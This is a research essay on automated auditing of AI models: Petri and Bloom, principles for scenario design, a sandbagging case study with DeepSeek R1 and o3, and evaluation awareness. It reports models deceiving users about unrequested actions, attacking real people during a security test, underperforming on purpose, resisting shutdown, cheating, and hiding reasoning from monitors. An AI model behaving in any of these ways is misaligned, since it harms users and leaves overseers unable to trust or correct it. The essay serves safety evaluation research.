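The auditor steers the search within a conversation, choosing each move after it sees the previous reply, though people do much of the steering between conversations. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) advises researchers to try draft seeds on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily, to see whether a seed can draw out any behavior. Uesato and colleagues had used weaker versions of an agent for a similar reason.

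The January 2026 version had 181 seeds, 70 of them new. Anthropic ran each target on every seed with two different auditors and had three judges score each transcript, which gave 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results. Grok 4 deceived users more than any other model, often by taking an action that nobody had requested and then misdescribing it when the user asked. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many seeds give a target the chance to misbehave, a number Anthropic calls largely arbitrary.

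Petri looks for unexpected behavior across many situations. Its companion tool *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), introduced two months later, measures a single behavior that the researcher names in advance. One model call works out what the behavior would look like, another invents scenarios, a third runs them, and a judge scores each run from 1 to 10. The elicitation rate is the share of runs that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviors in 16 models, with three sets of 100 runs for each pairing of behavior and model. The behaviors were encouraging a user's delusions, carrying out sabotage when instructed, resisting shutdown or replacement, and favoring oneself when supposed to judge neutrally.

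Bloom's developers tested it on Claude models with hidden instructions to show ten odd traits, such as flattery, and on the same models without the instructions. Bloom distinguished the two versions for nine of the traits. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as much as the altered one. On 40 transcripts that people also scored, the best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores.

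The measured rate of a behavior depends on which model runs the scenario. When the target was altered to become increasingly peppy, most tester models produced a gap of about 6 points between the altered and ordinary versions, while GPT-5 produced a gap of 1. Bloom also stops a conversation once the behavior appears, so a target with a 5% chance of showing it at each turn will score 5% in a one-turn test and 23% in a five-turn test. But models favored themselves less when they had more turns, because they could take back a biased first answer.

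### A named behavior can have several motives

Petri and Bloom both score how much misbehavior a transcript contains, so the judge can give the same score to misbehavior with different motives. For example, a model may resist replacement to survive, to finish its assigned task, or because the scenario seems to call for drama. Falsification has the same limit.

Bloom's sabotage test most clearly shows the gap between testing an agent's abilities and revealing its goals. The system prompt tells the target to secretly pursue a harmful side goal, because the target otherwise has no reason to. Gupta and colleagues say the test measures ability, not "intrinsic motivation". A high score means the target can carry out covert sabotage and is willing to do so on request. This is useful to know, but it does not show what the target would do without the request.

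Bloom also isn't built for matched pairs, like the two mazes that differ only in where the cheese is. Gupta and colleagues warn that it doesn't suit tests that change exactly one word, because the simulated user and tools respond differently in each run. Bloom can hold the prompt fixed in single-turn tests, but an agent that has to open files and act on them needs more than one turn.

Studies that compare motives have mostly started from a particular act. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software. The model often reasoned that its victims were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation to test whether this belief explained the attacks. The model frequently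 attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. This is evidence against innocent confusion as a full explanation, but it doesn't prove that the model knowingly chose to do harm, because a direct question may prompt reasoning that the model doesn't follow while it works. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

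### Twenty environments and five principles

In a 2026 project for MATS, a research training program in AI safety, Gerson and Aditya studied how to build scenarios for investigating why a model misbehaved. They were concerned with a future case in which a company catches a model putting a security hole into the code that monitors it. The right response depends on whether the model was scheming or had misunderstood its instructions. After building more than 20 environments, they proposed five principles for designing them, each with an example that breaks it and a way to check for the problem.

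| Principle | Environment that breaks it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The behavior has uncertain causes | A math tutor, told not to reveal answers, refuses a student who asks for one. It is plainly following instructions. | Does the model's reasoning point at once to a single explanation? |
| The behavior is surprising | While writing to investors, a model discloses that the company's product serves mass surveillance. Training for honesty predicts this. | Does the behavior match a well-known tendency? |
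| The user's intent is clear | A model resists shutdown when nobody has told it whether shutdown or its task comes first. | Does the behavior disappear when the instructions state the priority? |
| Nothing nudges the model | A note from an "earlier instance" tells the model to leave a file out of its report in order to avoid retraining. | Does the environment supply both the bad act and a reason for it? |
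| The setting is realistic | The code of a number-guessing game gives away where the answer is stored. | Could this happen in the real world? |

Gerson and Aditya expect clear intent, realism and the absence of nudges to matter for other tests too, including tests of a model's values. Uncertainty and surprise mainly make an environment good practice for investigators, but don't make it informative in the sense of the disagreement score. If three motives would all lead a model to cheat at the guessing game, the investigator can't tell them apart by watching it cheat again, and has to build variants in which the motives lead to different actions.

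An environment can satisfy some principles and break others. The letter to investors is realistic and contains no nudge, but the outcome is predictable. The guessing game produces surprising behavior, but a model may think the exposed answer is a deliberate puzzle, like those in hacking competitions. A search that scored scenarios on only one of these properties could therefore find scenarios that lack the others.

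#### Underperformance that vanished

Their most detailed case concerns sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. They rebuilt an earlier test from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, in which a model takes an arithmetic test that determines whether it can be deployed. According to a documentation file, a model scoring above 50% will not be deployed and will have knowledge removed by further training. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model from China, can score nearly 100%, but it scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs. OpenAI's o3 did so in 31.6% of runs. Both models initially appeared to be protecting themselves.

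R1's written reasoning suggested instead that it underperformed out of obedience. The reasoning kept returning to the testers' statement that they wanted to determine whether the model could be deployed. Since models that scored above 50% would not be deployed, R1 concluded that the testers wanted a low score.

Gerson and Aditya tried two rewrites of the documentation, both longer and without the misleading sentence. One added a comment above the section on consequences, telling models to ignore that section because it was only for developers. The other moved the section to a change log at the bottom of the file, with a note that the policy still applied but that models should not see it during the test. R1's rate of low scores fell to 6.5% with the developer comment and 4.2% with the change log, close to its rate when it has a reason to do well. With the combined changes, o3's rate fell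 to 0%. Gerson and Aditya conclude that ambiguous instructions fully explain the sandbagging in both models.

The drop is strong evidence that the original scenario didn't show self-preservation. The claim that R1 and o3 care too little about deployment to underperform is less secure, because the rewrites clarified what the testers wanted but also made the threat less prominent, either by adding a comment telling the model to ignore it or by putting it at the end of a longer file. A model that would have protected itself might not have noticed the threat, or might have taken the comment as an instruction to disregard it. Testers could check this by counting only the runs in which the model's reasoning mentions the consequence and treats it as real, or by keeping the threat in plain view and adding one sentence asking for the model's best effort.

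### Why a search can favor bad scenarios

An automated search for the highest rate of underperformance would keep the original arithmetic test, at 60.5%, and discard the clarified version, at 4.2%. A confusing request is an easy way to produce failures, even when they don't reveal the agent's goals.

The disagreement score ranks the two versions in the opposite order. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to be underperforming to protect itself or because it misreads the request, and that the threat is easy to see in both versions. With the ambiguous wording, both kinds of model score low in 60% of runs, so a run gives no information about which explanation is correct. With the clear wording, the self-protecting model still scores low in 60% of runs, but the confused one does so in only 4%. A run now gives 0.30 bits of information, even though the tester expects far fewer low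 scores.

A search for bad acts also tends to favor leading scenarios. The note from an "earlier instance" suggests a bad act to the model and gives a reason for it, so it will often score well. An auditor model that adapts to the target's replies can also drift toward leading scenarios, adding a little more pressure each turn until the target complies.

Misleading scenarios are a bigger problem when scenarios that expose a wrong motive are rare. Gerson and Aditya found that current models generally don't misbehave consistently unless the setup is somewhat contrived. Suppose that, of every 1,000 scenarios a generator writes, 50 mislead the target and one exposes a wrong motive, and that the target misbehaves 60% of the time in both kinds. If the scenarios were ranked by how often the target misbehaves, 50 of the top 51 would be artifacts. Rerunning them would not separate the two kinds, because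 a confusing instruction would confuse the model again.

A search could instead run every promising scenario in two versions, one as written and one with the user's priorities spelled out, and score it by the lower of the two rates. The arithmetic test would then rank near the bottom. This method could also discard real evidence, since a model with a weak preference for avoiding retraining may still obey a clear order. It is safest to treat the score as a measure of how far a model will go against instructions it understands. Gerson and Aditya think cheating in realistic coding tasks is promising to study, because current models do it without needing a very contrived setup.

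### When the model suspects a test

A language model, unlike a driving system, may recognize a generated scenario as a test and behave differently because of it. Its behavior, good or bad, might then reflect its suspicion that it is being tested rather than its goals.

The newest models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. In one pre-launch test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, according to an account of the findings by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

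A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2, which come from examining the model's internal states as well as its text. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge linked awareness of being tested to a particular choice the model made. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, these figures don't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

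In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that offered an easy way to cheat, with and without an opening line that called it part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The line cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. It made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). peralice calls this quick test of one environment tentative, but it suggests that a low rate of misbehavior in an obvious test is no longer reliable evidence of how an agent behaves elsewhere.

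*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) reports a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide how to respond. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated changed little, but telling it what the evaluation measured raised its success rate substantially if the description was correct and lowered it if the description was wrong. The gaps were largest in the models that most often guessed the evaluation's purpose wrongly.

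The two results may be consistent, because the line that peralice added also hinted at what the benchmark measured. If so, a tester needs to know what the model thinks the scenario is for, as well as whether it suspects a test. R1 misread what the arithmetic test was for, even though it was openly told that it was being evaluated.

#### Filtering for realism

Petri 2.0 uses a classifier to check each of the auditor's messages before it reaches the target, and the auditor rewrites any that look implausible. Anthropic also revised the seeds by hand, adding specific names and places, removing claims that nobody was watching, and moving the opportunity to misbehave to a later, less conspicuous point. On Claude models, the classifier alone cut the rate at which targets voiced suspicion by a median of 37.2%, the revised seeds alone by 21.7%, and the two together by 47.3%. Anthropic had no firm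 evidence about suspicion that models did not voice.

Most kinds of misbehavior stayed about as common after these changes, but several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because some targets no longer noticed the opportunity among the ordinary material around it. A low score in a realistic scenario is therefore also hard to interpret unless the tester confirms that the target noticed the opportunity.

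After the runs, Bloom's judge also rates each transcript for how unrealistic it is and for signs that the target suspected a test, and the researcher can drop those that score 7 or more out of 10. In a test of how far Claude Sonnet 4.5 favors itself, this filtering slightly raised the rate of bias. Such filtering gets harder as models suspect tests more often. If in 96% of runs a model even considered that it might be in a test, dropping all of those runs would leave four in every 100, and those four might be the ones in which the model was least attentive.

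Another approach is to replace invented parts of the scenario with real ones. Anthropic gave the auditor a library of system prompts, tool definitions and code from actual deployments. Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that took over Petri from Anthropic, goes further with an add-on described in *Petri Dish*. It runs the target inside the software that normally surrounds it, such as a coding assistant with its own prompts and tools, while the auditor writes the user's side. Better imitation of users alone does less. In *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, Anthropic fellows taught models to write prompts that were hard to tell from those of real users, but this did little to make the audits more realistic.

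Filters based on what a model writes also miss anything it leaves out. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, and OpenAI found that agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching, 凤凰网 reports. A search that kept the scenarios in which the model expressed the least suspicion could therefore select ones in which it suspects a test but doesn't mention it.

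Some cues that a scenario is a test cannot be removed without spoiling it. Petri 2.0 distinguishes cues in the environment, such as a clumsily planted temptation, from cues in the task itself, such as unusual authority, access to secrets or contradictory goals. The classifier aims to remove only the environmental cues, because the task cues are what the scenario is testing. This is a serious obstacle for a search that tries to separate motives, because two motives lead to different acts only when they conflict, and a neatly arranged conflict helps make a scenario look like a test. Real use has no staged conflicts, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial auditing. Unlike a search, however, monitoring cannot create revealing situations and has to wait for them to occur.
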